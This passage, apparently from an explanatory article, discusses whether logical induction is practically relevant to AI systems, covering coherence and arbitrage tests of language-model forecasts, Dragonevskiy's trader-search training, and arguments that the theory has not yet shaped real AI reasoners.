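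A logical inductor's current prices also equal its expected future prices, and researchers have tested language models for a related property. According to Andrews, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the models' forecasts violate a condition of this kind and that further training reduced the violations. Ordinary probability theory already implies the property, so testing for it doesn't require logical induction.

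### The dispute over practical relevance

The best argument that the theory is relevant is that it explains why simple coherence tests go wrong. A model that answers 50% to everything can pass a fixed list of checks, but it isn't a logical inductor, because a trader can keep buying sentences that later turn out to be theorems. The logical induction criterion covers both coherence and accuracy by admitting every efficient trader. Dragonevskiy had to add a separate accuracy penalty to get a similar effect. He also took a step from a fixed list of checks towards a search over traders by training a small network to find profitable trades without being told which ones were valid. The network learned to put about 75% of its budget on genuine opportunities, up from about half.

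Coherence tests also become more valuable as AI systems answer questions that people can't easily check. Researchers can already compare models using the 3,000 checks that Paleka and colleagues have published on questions that resolve by 2028.

The best argument that logical induction hasn't shaped real AI reasoners is that these methods don't need it. De Finetti's theorem from the 1930s is enough to test a finite list of forecasts for coherence, and Holland's bucket brigade is about 30 years older than logical induction. Logical induction's new theorems concern infinite sequences of prices, so they don't predict how a particular language model will behave. Ordinary methods also solve part of the problem, since GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent just from being given all the questions together.

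The argument against is stronger at present. Of the work on language models described here, only Dragonevskiy's training method draws directly on logical induction, and its results are limited to small models. Arbitrage has proved useful as a measurement, but nobody has yet shown that a market of traders makes a practical AI system reason better than simply averaging the same predictors with the same computing time.
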